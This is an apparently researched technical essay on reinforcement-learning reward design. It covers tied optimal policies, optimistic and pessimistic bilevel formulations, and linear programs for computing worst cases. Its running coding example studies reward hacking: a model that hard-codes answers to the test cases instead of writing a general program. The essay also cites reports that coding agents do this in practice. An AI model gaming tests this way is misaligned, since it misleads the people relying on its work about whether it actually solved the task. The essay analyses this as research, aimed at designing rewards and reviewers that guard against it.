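# When many policies maximize the designed reward: which one training delivers

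## Why one reward can have many best policies

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward behavior that earns more. The reward's designer may give one point per win in a game, and often gives a language model that writes code one point whenever the code passes a set of automated tests. The right behavior and several wrong ones can all earn the maximum reward, in which case maximizing it does not determine which of them the trained system ends up with. This differs from the problem that most discussions address, where the reward favors the wrong behavior.

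### The basic terms

Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), $(S, A, T, r, \gamma, \rho)$. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for the probability of each next state, a reward $r$, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes writing text as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action appends the next token (a word or piece of a word).

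The symbols for the two rewards come from *Checking the Checkers* by Gupta and Joshi (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders.

- Policy: $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- Return: $J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$, the discounted reward a policy collects on average.
- Designed reward: $\tilde r(s,a)$, the reward the learner actually trains on.
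- Intended reward: $r^*(s,a)$, the score that expresses what the designer wants, which the learner does not see.
- Optimal set: $\Pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$, all policies that earn the highest possible designed reward.
- Near-optimal set: $\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \ge \max J_{\tilde r} - \varepsilon\}$, all policies within a slack $\varepsilon$ of the highest.

The intended reward appears in neither of the last two lines.

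Two further tools make policies easier to compare. The occupancy measure of a policy is its expected discounted number of visits to each state and action, $m_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains that return is a complicated function of the policy but a simple weighted sum of visits, $J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, m_\pi(s,a)$. If two different occupancy measures tie for the maximum, every blend of them therefore ties as well, so infinitely many occupancy measures are optimal. KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$, measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from a distribution $p$. It is zero when the two agree and large when $q$ often produces outcomes that $p$ rarely produces.

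### A coding model with two ways to pass

Suppose a model must write one program for a task, and there are only three programs it can write. It earns a reward of 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Each program's base probability is how often the model writes it before training on this reward.

| Output | Base probability | Designed reward | Designed reward with inspection (average) | Intended reward |
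|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a general program | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: a program that handles only the test cases | 0.03 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: a failing program | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy here is three probabilities, $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Its designed return is $p_A + p_B$ and its intended return is $p_A$. For the untrained model, these are 0.15 and 0.12. Every policy that never writes C maximizes the designed return, but the intended returns of these policies cover the full range from 0 (always writing B) to 1 (always writing A). The policies also differ in KL divergence from the base model, which is $\log(1/0.12) \approx 2.12$ for always writing A and $\log(1/0.03) \approx 3.51$ for always writing B, but the designed reward does not include KL divergence.

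Output B is plausible. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight input-output pairs, such as 12 and its prime factors 2, 2, 3. A short program that factorizes any number reproduces all eight, but so does a lookup table of the eight answers, which fails on 9. Dong and colleagues think such memorizing is unlikely when the model also has a description of the task in words. That may be too hopeful, because current coding agents do hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

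The inspected variant adds a reviewer who catches B one time in ten and then gives it 0, so B earns 0.9 on average. The designed return becomes $p_A + 0.9\,p_B$, and always writing A is now the only optimal policy. But the near-optimal set contains every policy with $0.1\,p_B + p_C \le \varepsilon$. With a slack of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the model can write B half the time, and with a slack of 0.1 it can write B every time. Among policies that always give the same output, the best unacceptable one earns 0.1 less than the best acceptable one, a gap called the margin.

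### Four sources of ties

In navigation tasks, policies tie when different routes earn the same return, which matters only if the designer cares which route the agent takes. If the only reward is at a goal and later rewards count for less, every shortest path is optimal, so a state can have several optimal actions, as *DrS* (2024) notes. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a square grid with a reward of 1 at each corner and none elsewhere. From the center, all four moves are equally good by symmetry.

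Wu and colleagues construct a case where the designer cares which of the tied policies the learner follows. On a four-by-four grid, one goal is worth 3 to the learner and another is worth 2. The designer wants the learner to cross a particular square on the way to the goal worth 2, and may place a bonus of at most 1 on that square. With the full bonus, the route through the square earns 1 + 2 = 3, the same as the route to the other goal. The designer's own payoff is 1 on the first route and 0 on the second. With any smaller bonus, the unwanted route earns the learner strictly more, so the designer can do no better than a tie. In language models, the analogous ties are between chains of reasoning. Xu argues that these ties are common because many valid chains lead to the same answer.

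Pass-or-fail rewards produce ties on a larger scale, because every accepted output earns the same reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. Any distribution over those three earns the full reward of 1, whether it always gives the same output or keeps the variety of the base model. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, claim that without a term rewarding variety, any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single output, but their argument shows only that some optimal solution does. It uses a theorem of linear programming by which some optimum lies at a corner of the set of distributions, which does not rule out optima elsewhere. In the coding example, a model that writes A and B equally often also earns 1.

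How many wrong outputs pass depends on the tests. MBPP, a widely used collection of small Python tasks, has about 3 tests per task, while an extended version has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on the original tests and audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected. About 48 percent were wrong, and many of the rest failed only because of faults in the extra tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls it a silent false positive when tests accept a wrong output.

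Whether a grading error creates a tie depends on whether it repeats. If a grader accepted wrong programs at random 10 percent of the time, each would earn 0.1 on average and a correct program would earn 1, so they would not tie. Zhang points out that a wrong program that passes a fixed test suite once will pass it every time. It earns 1 on each attempt, so it belongs in the optimal set with the correct program.

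A third source is states that training never visits. Wu and colleagues prove that an occupancy measure determines the policy only in states with a positive number of visits; the policy can be anything elsewhere. Return depends only on visits, so changing the behavior in an unvisited state doesn't change the return, as long as the policy still reaches the same states. With ten unvisited states and four actions in each, a single optimal policy has $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic variants with identical return. For a language model, the unvisited states include all the prompts left out of training, where behavior may matter a good deal.

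The last source is reward differences too small for training to detect, which are not exact ties but can act like them in a run of limited length. GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group average. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group gives no signal. Suppose the model in the inspected variant has stopped writing C and writes A and B equally often. Each response then has a 5 percent chance of being a B that the reviewer catches. A group of eight, the size Zhang used, contains no caught B with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so about two thirds of the groups give no information about the difference between A and B. The remaining third make B less likely, so a long enough run should remove it, but a short one might not.

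How often the model already produces an output also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues used deliberately faulty graders. The damage tracked the faulty pattern's reward advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. When the word "python" triggered the fault, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. The model did not learn to exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because the fault's reward advantage was too low. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), limited data can also hold training at a simpler policy with a lower return, and existing safety guarantees assume "near enough" convergence to a safe optimum. For a real training run, it therefore usually makes sense to examine the set of near-optimal policies.

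### Why random rewards rarely tie and designed rewards often do

Several theorems seem to imply that exact ties are rare. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains a short proof that a tie for the maximum has probability zero when each state's reward is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Let the vectors $x$ and $x'$ be the visits of two policies, and let $r$ be the vector of state rewards. If $x$ and $x'$ differ, the policies tie only when $(x - x') \cdot r = 0$. The rewards that satisfy this equation form a slice with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, and finitely many such slices still have no volume. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the corresponding result for discounted visits from any state. There is also a result for random environments with a fixed reward. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward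 Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that for any state reward that is not constant, almost every randomly drawn environment has exactly one optimal deterministic policy.

Designers often give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, often in a symmetric environment, and such rewards lie exactly on the slices that random draws miss. They have good reason not to draw rewards at random. When *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) sampled about ten million random rewards for a small task, only 0.05 percent made the target policy optimal. The environment may also be exceptional. In Xu's model of text generation, each token leads to one certain next state. Such deterministic environments make up a negligible share of those that Harwood and colleagues average over, so their theorem does not rule out ties there.

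Changing the reward values may not help either. The coding reward depends only on whether the tests pass, so A and B receive the same amount whatever values the designer chooses for passing and failing. The same problem arises in Wu and colleagues' grid. After they remove one obstacle, each of the two competing routes has an alternative that collects the same rewards, and no bonus on the designer's square can make either route in a pair score higher than the other.

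A designer who can reward individual behaviors can easily break ties. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small bonus for following one optimal policy makes it the unique optimum. In the coding example, an extra 0.001 for A would make always writing A the unique optimum, and an accidental extra 0.001 for B would do the same for always writing B. More generally, Xu proves that a small change in the reward changes the best achievable return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the size of the change, but where two actions tie, an equally small change can switch which action is best.

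Choosing a reward at random also does not remove two of the sources of ties. Policies that differ only in unvisited states have the same visit vector, so every reward scores them equally. And if a random reward breaks a tie by only 0.0001, it makes no practical difference to a training run that cannot detect a difference that small.

### Three separate questions

Someone who wants to know whether a reward guarantees acceptable behavior could be asking any of three things, and the answers can differ.

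Whether the optimal set contains a good policy depends on its optimistic value, the highest intended return of any policy in the set. The coding reward's optimal set does contain a good policy, since always writing A is optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward, and that a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. A designer with complete freedom over the reward can therefore always make a good policy optimal.

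Whether all best policies are good depends on the lowest intended return in the same set, the pessimistic value. For the coding reward, the answer is no. In the inspected variant, the answer is yes for the optimal set but no for the near-optimal set with a slack of 0.1. An average over the optimal set would not replace either answer. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) considers such an average and rejects it because finding optimal policies is intractable in its environments. Even where the average is feasible, it can mislead. Always writing A and always writing B average to an intended return of 0.5, though neither policy has that return.

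The designed reward does not determine which of its best policies training reaches, so theorists sometimes settle this by assumption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, numbers all possible outcome distributions and breaks ties in favor of the lowest number. This rule is enough for a proof, but it does not describe how training works. Zhang's experiments suggest that the starting model matters. The wrong programs that earned reward already appeared in samples from the untrained models, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps, though these were small models and short runs. In the coding example, the base model writes A four times as often as B, which is some reason to expect more of A after training, but a designer who examined only the reward would not find this difference.

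## Stating the design problem with its best case and its worst case

A designer chooses a reward, and training then looks for a policy that maximizes it. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem: one party chooses first, and a second party optimizes given that choice. The optimal set now depends on the designer's choice, so write it as $\Pi^*(\tilde r)$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards available to the designer. The design problem is then

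$$\max_{\tilde r \in \mathcal{R}} \; J_{r^*}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \Pi^*(\tilde r).$$

If a reward has a single optimal policy, this formula scores the reward by that policy's intended return. If a reward has several optimal policies with different intended returns, the formula does not determine its score, so the problem is not yet well defined. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) marks this ambiguity by putting quotation marks around "min" in its general formulation, which minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a payoff.

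The limits on $\mathcal{R}$ matter because a designer with complete freedom would have no difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the designer may only add bonuses, in certain states and up to a total budget. Their main application is a network defender who lures an attacker with fake hosts. The defender can add bait but cannot change what the real targets are worth to the attacker. Someone who trains a coding model on automated tests faces a different limit, since the reward can depend only on what the tests detect.

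### Leaders and followers

The bilevel problem comes from economics. Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces it to the 1934 thesis of Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied two firms that sell the same good. The larger firm, the leader, sets its output first, knowing how the smaller firm, the follower, will respond.

Suppose the profit per unit is 12 minus the total output of both firms. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If the leader commits to 6 units, the follower's best response is 3 units, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The leader gains by anticipating the follower's response, which it can do because the follower has exactly one best response to any output the leader chooses. The ambiguity in the design problem therefore does not arise here.

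Game theorists now call any problem with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. In reward design, the designer is the leader and the learner is the follower. Salas offers several interpretations of such a game, including one that suits reward design well, in which there is only the leader's problem and the follower is the leader's model of what will happen next. Training doesn't select among optimal policies to help or hurt the designer, so the designer just needs some assumption about which one it will produce.

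### The two standard assumptions

The optimistic version assumes that the learner reaches whichever optimal policy suits the designer best. The pessimistic version assumes the worst one:

$$V_{\text{opt}} = \sup_{\tilde r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi^*(\tilde r)} J_{r^*}(\pi), \qquad V_{\text{pess}} = \sup_{\tilde r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi^*(\tilde r)} J_{r^*}(\pi).$$

The inner maximum and minimum are the optimistic and pessimistic values of a single reward. The outer "sup" (supremum) is the smallest upper bound on those values as the reward varies. It equals the maximum if some reward attains it, but sometimes none does.

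In game theory, a solution of the optimistic version is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and a solution of the pessimistic version is called a weak one. Wu and colleagues credit these notions to a 1988 paper by Breton and colleagues. The names can mislead. The strong equilibrium comes with the weaker guarantee because its value holds only if ties break in the designer's favor.

For any reward, the pessimistic value cannot exceed the optimistic value. The two are equal if all of the reward's optimal policies have the same intended return, as when there is only one optimal policy.

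The two versions can recommend different rewards. Suppose the designer in the coding example can either use the tests alone or add the reviewer for 0.01. With the reviewer, the general program A earns more than the hard-coded program B.

| Reward | Optimistic value minus cost | Pessimistic value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1 | 0 |
| Tests and reviewer | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Under the optimistic assumption, the designer should dismiss the reviewer, because the plain tests already allow a model that always writes A. Under the pessimistic assumption, the reviewer is worth nearly the full value of the task. More generally, an optimistic designer will never spend resources on a safeguard that only breaks ties.

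### The grid world worked through

In the four-by-four grid of Wu and colleagues, the best-case and worst-case versions of the problem differ as much as the payoffs allow. The learner gets 3 for reaching the goal at square (4,1) and 2 for reaching the goal at (4,3). The designer can place a bonus $x$ between 0 and 1 on square (3,3), which is on the way to the second goal. The designer receives 1 if the learner crosses that square and 0 otherwise. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and reaching either goal ends the game.

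The learner therefore earns $2 + x$ on the route through (3,3) and 3 on the route to (4,1).

| Bonus $x$ | Learner's return through (3,3) | Learner's return at (4,1) | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the full bonus produces a tie, so $V_{\text{opt}} = 1$ and $V_{\text{pess}} = 0$.

A designer who solves the optimistic version will use the whole budget and expect a payoff of 1, but the actual payoff may be 0, the lowest possible. The pessimistic version can't help the designer choose a bonus, because every bonus has a worst case of 0, but it does show that no reward within this budget guarantees anything better. Wu and colleagues report that the standard optimistic method was also sensitive to ties in their numerical experiments, so the problem may not be limited to hand-built examples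 like this one.

### Why there may be no best worst case

With a larger budget, the designer in the grid world can make the good route strictly better for the learner, which breaks the tie but creates another difficulty. Suppose the budget is 3, the learner can collect the bonus only once, and each unit of bonus lowers the designer's payoff by 0.1 whether or not the learner collects it. The designer's payoffs are then as follows.

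- For $x < 1$, the learner goes to (4,1), and the designer gets $-0.1x$.
- For $x = 1$, the designer gets $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ in the best case and $-0.1$ in the worst case.
- For $x > 1$, the learner goes through (3,3), and the designer gets $1 - 0.1x$.

Under the pessimistic assumption, a bonus of 1.1 yields 0.89, a bonus of 1.01 yields 0.899, and a bonus of 1.001 yields 0.8999. The supremum is 0.9, but no bonus reaches it, because at $x = 1$ the worst-case payoff drops to $-0.1$. There is therefore no best reward. The same happens with the coding reviewer if reviews cost money. Against a perfect maximizer, reviewing one program in a hundred works as well as reviewing one in ten and costs less. Reviewing one in a thousand costs even less, but a review rate of zero fails.

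The optimistic version has a solution here, at exactly $x = 1$, where the good route ties with another. If the tie breaks the wrong way, this is the worst bonus the designer could choose between 0 and 3. The tie arises because a designer who wants the bonus to be as small as possible lowers it until the good route is only just optimal. So even if ties are rare among randomly drawn rewards, optimizing the reward can produce one.

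Salas gives an example in which $x$ can be negative. The follower chooses $y$ between 0 and 1 to maximize $xy$, and the leader wants to minimize $|x| + y$. We can read $y$ as the probability of an unwanted action and $x$ as the reward for it. Any negative $x$ makes the follower choose $y = 0$, so the leader can bring $|x| + y$ as close to 0 as it likes. But at $x = 0$ every $y$ is optimal for the follower, and in the worst case $y = 1$, so $|x| + y = 1$.

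Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games*, prove that under standard assumptions of continuity and compactness (roughly, that the sets involved are closed and bounded), some pair of a leader's decision and an optimal response attains the pessimistic supremum. In the grid, this pair is a bonus of 1 with the route through (3,3), which gives the designer 0.9. But a bonus of 1 also permits a worse response, so the designer could receive the supremum at the tie but is not guaranteed to.

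Along with smoothness and compactness, Pujara and Sinha state the usual condition for a pessimistic optimum to exist, which is that the solution map is lower semicontinuous. The solution map assigns to each reward its set of optimal policies. It is lower semicontinuous at a reward if, for every policy that is optimal there, all slightly different rewards have an optimal policy close to it. In the grid, this fails at $x = 1$. The route to (4,1) is optimal there, but for a bonus slightly above 1, neither that route nor any policy close to it is optimal.

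This condition is very restrictive in reward design. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polyhedron, and the optimal ones form one of its finitely many faces (a corner, an edge and so on). A small change in the reward either leaves the optimal face unchanged or shrinks it to a smaller one. If it shrinks, some corner of the old face is no longer close to any optimal point, and lower semicontinuity fails. The condition can therefore hold throughout a continuous range of rewards only if they all have the same optimal face, so the designer's choice among them doesn't affect which behavior is optimal.

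Salas presents a theorem that guarantees a pessimistic optimum when the follower's problem is linear and the leader changes the follower's constraints while the objective stays fixed. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, but the theorem does not cover reward design, because a reward designer changes the follower's objective and leaves the constraints fixed.

Lower semicontinuity is sufficient but not necessary for a pessimistic optimum to exist. The original grid, with a budget of 1, violates it at $x = 1$ and still has a pessimistic optimum, since every bonus attains the value of 0. Deepan and colleagues also prove that continuity holds at "most" problems in a technical sense, so the failures are exceptional, but keeping the bonus small leads to exactly these exceptional points.

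There are at least two ways around the difficulty. The designer can choose from a finite list of rewards, one of which must have the highest pessimistic value, or take the worst case over the near-optimal set instead of the optimal set. Salas shows that in the example with $xy$, allowing a slack of $\varepsilon$ makes the follower's set of responses change continuously, and presents an existence theorem for a class of such problems. That theorem requires a strictly curved objective for the follower, which an MDP does not have, but the argument still applies. Blending a near-optimal policy with a small share of an optimal one gives a policy strictly within the slack, so it remains within the slack after a small enough change in the reward.

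In the grid with costs, suppose the learner may lose up to 0.1 in return. With a bonus above 1, taking the route to (4,1) with probability $q$ loses $q(x - 1)$, so $q$ can be as high as $0.1/(x-1)$, or 1 if that is smaller. For $x \ge 1.1$ the designer's worst case is

$$1 - \frac{0.1}{x - 1} - 0.1x,$$

which is highest at $x = 2$, where it equals 0.7. There is now a definite best bonus, and it is well clear of the tie. Compared with the unreachable 0.9, the designer spends another 0.1 on the bonus and accepts a 10 percent chance of the wrong route. Since real training runs rarely reach an exact optimum, this seems the more realistic version of the worst case anyway.

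### Rules between the two extremes

A designer may know something about how ties break. The Bayesian approach, which Salas credits to a 1996 paper by Mallozzi and Morgan, represents this knowledge as a belief, a probability distribution over the optimal responses to each decision. The designer then optimizes the expected payoff under that belief. The optimistic version puts all the probability on the optimal response that is best for the designer, and the pessimistic version puts it all on the worst. Salas calls an even spread over the optimal responses the neutral belief.

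Salas constructs a problem in which these beliefs lead to different decisions. The leader wants the follower's response to be as low as possible. Three decisions matter:

| Leader's decision | Possible responses | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 to 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An optimistic leader chooses 8, a pessimistic leader chooses 0, and a neutral leader chooses 10. The optimistic choice has the worst possible outcome in the table.

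The neutral belief makes an assumption, because it depends on how one describes the options. With the two passing programs A and B, an even spread over all optimal policies gives an expected intended return of 0.5. If there were nine ways to hard-code the test cases and one general program, the same rule would give 0.1, even if the training process were the same. A belief based on evidence seems preferable. A designer who thought that training preserves the untrained model's four-to-one ratio of A to B would expect an intended return of 0.8. Salas suggests that leaders could refine their beliefs by learning from observed behavior, but describes this as future work.

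Moreover, a belief gives only a forecast, and it does not always restore an optimum. Suppose the designer in the grid with costs believes that the tie at $x = 1$ breaks well with probability 0.8. The expected payoff there is 0.7, but bonuses just above 1 still yield almost 0.9, so there is again no best bonus. The existence theorem for the Bayesian approach requires the belief to change continuously with the leader's decision. Here it jumps from certainty of the wrong route below 1, to 0.8 at 1, to certainty of the right route above 1.

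Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, need a rule for a designer with two aims of unequal rank. They study a principal who pays an agent to reach a target state. The principal wants the agent to arrive with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, wants to pay as little as possible. The principal also does not know which of several reward functions the agent has. The paper breaks ties in two steps:

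1. If some optimal policy fails the requirement on reaching the target, the agent follows such a policy.
2. If all optimal policies meet the requirement, the agent follows the one that costs the principal most.

Both steps are pessimistic. Unlike the ordinary pessimistic version, this rule puts the requirement before the cost, so a lower cost cannot make up for a missed target.

The paper illustrates each step with a small example. In the first, staying put is worth 0 to the agent and moving to the target is worth $-1$. A payment of 1 for moving creates a tie, so under the first step the agent never moves. In the second, the agent also has an action that reaches the target only half the time, and the principal offers 2 for each attempt with either action. Every optimal policy eventually reaches the target, but the reliable action costs the principal 2, while the unreliable one takes two attempts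 on average and so costs an average of 4. Under the second step, the agent uses the unreliable action.

The first example also shows that there may be no cheapest payment that works, since any payment above 1 suffices but a payment of exactly 1 does not. Savas and colleagues therefore settle for payments within a small amount of the lower limit on cost. A rule of this kind may suit a designer with both a hard safety requirement and a budget. Pujara and Sinha note that researchers often avoid requirements that depend on the follower's response, because some tied responses may satisfy them and others may not. The two-step rule counts the reward as a failure in that case.

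### Which rule alignment research adopts

Some researchers have formulated AI alignment as a bilevel problem, with the designer at the upper level and the trained system at the lower level. Three such frameworks treat ties differently, and none uses the pessimistic rule.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that policies never tie for the highest reward. At the lower level of its framework, a policy maximizes a reward with adjustable parameters. At the upper level, the designer evaluates that policy and adjusts the parameters. The paper treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare samples of behavior and a reward model learns from their choices, as a special case. Its main point is that the samples come from the current policy, so changing the reward also changes the data used to judge that reward.

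The paper states that it covers only cases where the lower level has a unique optimum, and says that this requires a tabular policy (one with a separate probability for each action in each state) or a similar softmax form. Choosing such a form does not rule out ties. The coding model's policy is tabular, since it consists of three probabilities, yet infinitely many choices of those probabilities are optimal. The uniqueness assumption is harmless where it holds, because the optimistic and pessimistic values then agree, but without it the upper-level objective is not a well-defined function of the reward.

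Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, allow several optimal policies in their general formulation. They optimize the designer's objective over the reward and the policy together, subject to the policy being optimal for the reward. If several policies are optimal, this selects the best one for the designer, which is the optimistic rule, though they do not use that name in the formulation. They also prove that the optimal policy is unique if the lower-level problem includes a strongly curved regularization term, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The optimistic and pessimistic values are then equal, at least for that modified objective.

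Their method replaces the optimality constraint with a penalty, and they prove their guarantee for a relaxed problem in which the policy only has to be within a small slack of optimal. Slack made the pessimistic version more cautious, but in the optimistic version it can make a reward look better than it is. Take the original grid with a slack of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.9. The route through (3,3) earns 2.9 against a maximum of 3, so it is allowed in the relaxed problem, where the designer's payoff is 1. But a learner that fully maximized this reward would go to (4,1), and the designer would get 0. A larger penalty constant makes the slack smaller, so the bonus has to be closer to 1 for this to happen, but it can happen with any positive slack.

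Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, are the most explicit about ties. Their leader makes side payments to several followers, each solving its own MDP, and wants good collective behavior at low cost. They criticize earlier alignment work for assuming a unique optimum. Their own solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which they say fits followers willing to adopt policies that benefit the leader.

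Whether that assumption is reasonable for a trained system depends on how the training works. In the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, each update to the followers' policies uses the gradient of the leader's objective as well as the gradient of the followers' own returns. This pushes the policies toward the leader's preferred optimum, so a designer who deploys them has some reason for optimism, though the paper proves convergence only to a stationary point, which need not be the best solution. A designer who keeps only the side payments and has someone else train new followers on them loses this push, because the new training does not use the leader's objective. Likewise, the intended reward does not enter the coding model's updates when it trains only on test results.

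## Computing the best and worst case for a given reward

If an environment is small and the designer knows it completely, a computer can find the optimistic and pessimistic values of a reward exactly. The inputs are the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and both rewards. The calculation takes three linear programs, which maximize or minimize a weighted sum under linear constraints.

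### The three programs

The variables are visits to states and actions, because return is a weighted sum of visits. A table of nonnegative numbers $m(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a m(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\, m(s',a').$$

The left side counts visits to $s$, and the right side counts starts in $s$ plus discounted arrivals from other visits. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all such tables, and write $\langle r, m \rangle$ for $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,m(s,a)$. Following the formulation of Wu and colleagues, the designer solves:

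1. The highest designed return: $v^* = \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \langle \tilde r, m \rangle$.
2. The optimistic value: $\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \langle r^*, m \rangle$ subject to $\langle \tilde r, m \rangle \ge v^*$.
3. The pessimistic value: $\min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \langle r^*, m \rangle$ subject to $\langle \tilde r, m \rangle \ge v^*$.

Dividing each $m(s,a)$ by the total visits to $s$ turns a solution back into a policy. The four-by-four grid has at most 16 states and five actions (four moves and staying put), so each program has at most 80 variables, which is very few for a modern solver. With the full bonus of 1, the last two programs return 1 and 0, matching the hand calculation.

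The constraints that define $\mathcal{M}$ are linear, so $\mathcal{M}$ has flat sides. If $\gamma < 1$ or every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, $\mathcal{M}$ is also bounded, which makes it a polytope (a polygon generalized to any number of dimensions). All tables with the same designed return lie on a flat slice through the polytope. Raising the return moves this slice across the polytope, and the last part it touches is the optimal set, so the optimal set is always a face.

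In the coding example, the polytope is a triangle whose corners correspond to always writing A, always writing B and always writing C. The slice last touches the triangle along the whole edge between A and B with the plain tests, but only at corner A with the reviewer.

A linear function on a face reaches its maximum and minimum at corners, and the corners of $\mathcal{M}$ correspond to deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy attains the worst case. A designer who checks by hand can therefore ignore randomized policies.

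### How the worst case changes with slack

The designer replaces $v^*$ with $v^* - \varepsilon$ in the last two programs to cover a learner that does not fully reach the optimum. Wu and colleagues credit Gan and colleagues (2023) with studying this kind of worst case in Stackelberg games.

In the inspected example, the minimization becomes

$$\min\; p_A \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_A + 0.9\,p_B \ge 1 - \varepsilon, \quad p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, \quad p_A, p_B, p_C \ge 0.$$

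The first two constraints reduce to the earlier condition $0.1\,p_B + p_C \le \varepsilon$. Each unit of probability moved from A to B uses 0.1 of the slack $\varepsilon$, and each unit moved from A to C uses 1. Both moves reduce the intended return by the same amount, so the worst policy moves probability only to B. It has $p_B = \min(1, 10\varepsilon)$, which makes the worst case $\max(0, 1 - 10\varepsilon)$. This equals 1 at $\varepsilon = 0$, 0.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 0 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The best case is 1 for every $\varepsilon$.

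For a reviewer who catches B with probability $q > 0$, the same calculation gives a worst case of $\max(0, 1 - \varepsilon/q)$.

| Chance of catching B | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tests only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The last three rows all have a unique best policy and a pessimistic value of 1, but how well they protect a designer varies widely when training ends 0.01 or 0.05 below the maximum. A designer can therefore infer little about a learner that stops slightly short from the fact that the best policy is unique. A numerical solver's tolerance also acts as a small slack, so a worst case computed at exactly $\varepsilon = 0$ is unreliable when the margin is about as small as the tolerance.

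In any finite MDP with a bounded $\mathcal{M}$, the worst case is a convex, piecewise linear function of the slack, so the first increase in slack lowers it at least as much as any later increase of the same size.

Slack is also an average over prompts, so a policy can use all of it on a few of them. Suppose training draws equally from 100 prompts, each with its own versions of A, B and C, and the reviewer catches B one time in ten. A model with an average designed return of 0.99 could write the general program on 90 prompts and hard-code the answers to the other ten every time. Those ten might matter most to the designer, and if the intended reward gives them extra weight, the third program will find this policy.

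A designer can also start from a measured score. If the inspected model earns exactly 0.95, its intended return could be as high as 0.95 or as low as 0.5. It is 0.95 if the model never writes B and writes C in 5 percent of cases, and 0.5 if it writes A and B equally often.

### A proof of the worst case

The worst case also comes with a proof that is easy to check. In the inspected example, every policy satisfies

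$$\text{intended return} \ge 10 \times \text{designed return} - 9.$$

For the three programs, the inequality becomes $1 \ge 1$, $0 \ge 0$ and $0 \ge -9$, and it still holds when averaged over programs. A designed return of 0.95 therefore guarantees an intended return of at least 0.5.

For a general MDP and any weight $w \ge 0$, the corresponding statement is

$$J_{r^*}(\pi) \ge w\,J_{\tilde r}(\pi) - c(w), \qquad c(w) = \max_{\pi'} \left[\, w\,J_{\tilde r}(\pi') - J_{r^*}(\pi') \,\right].$$

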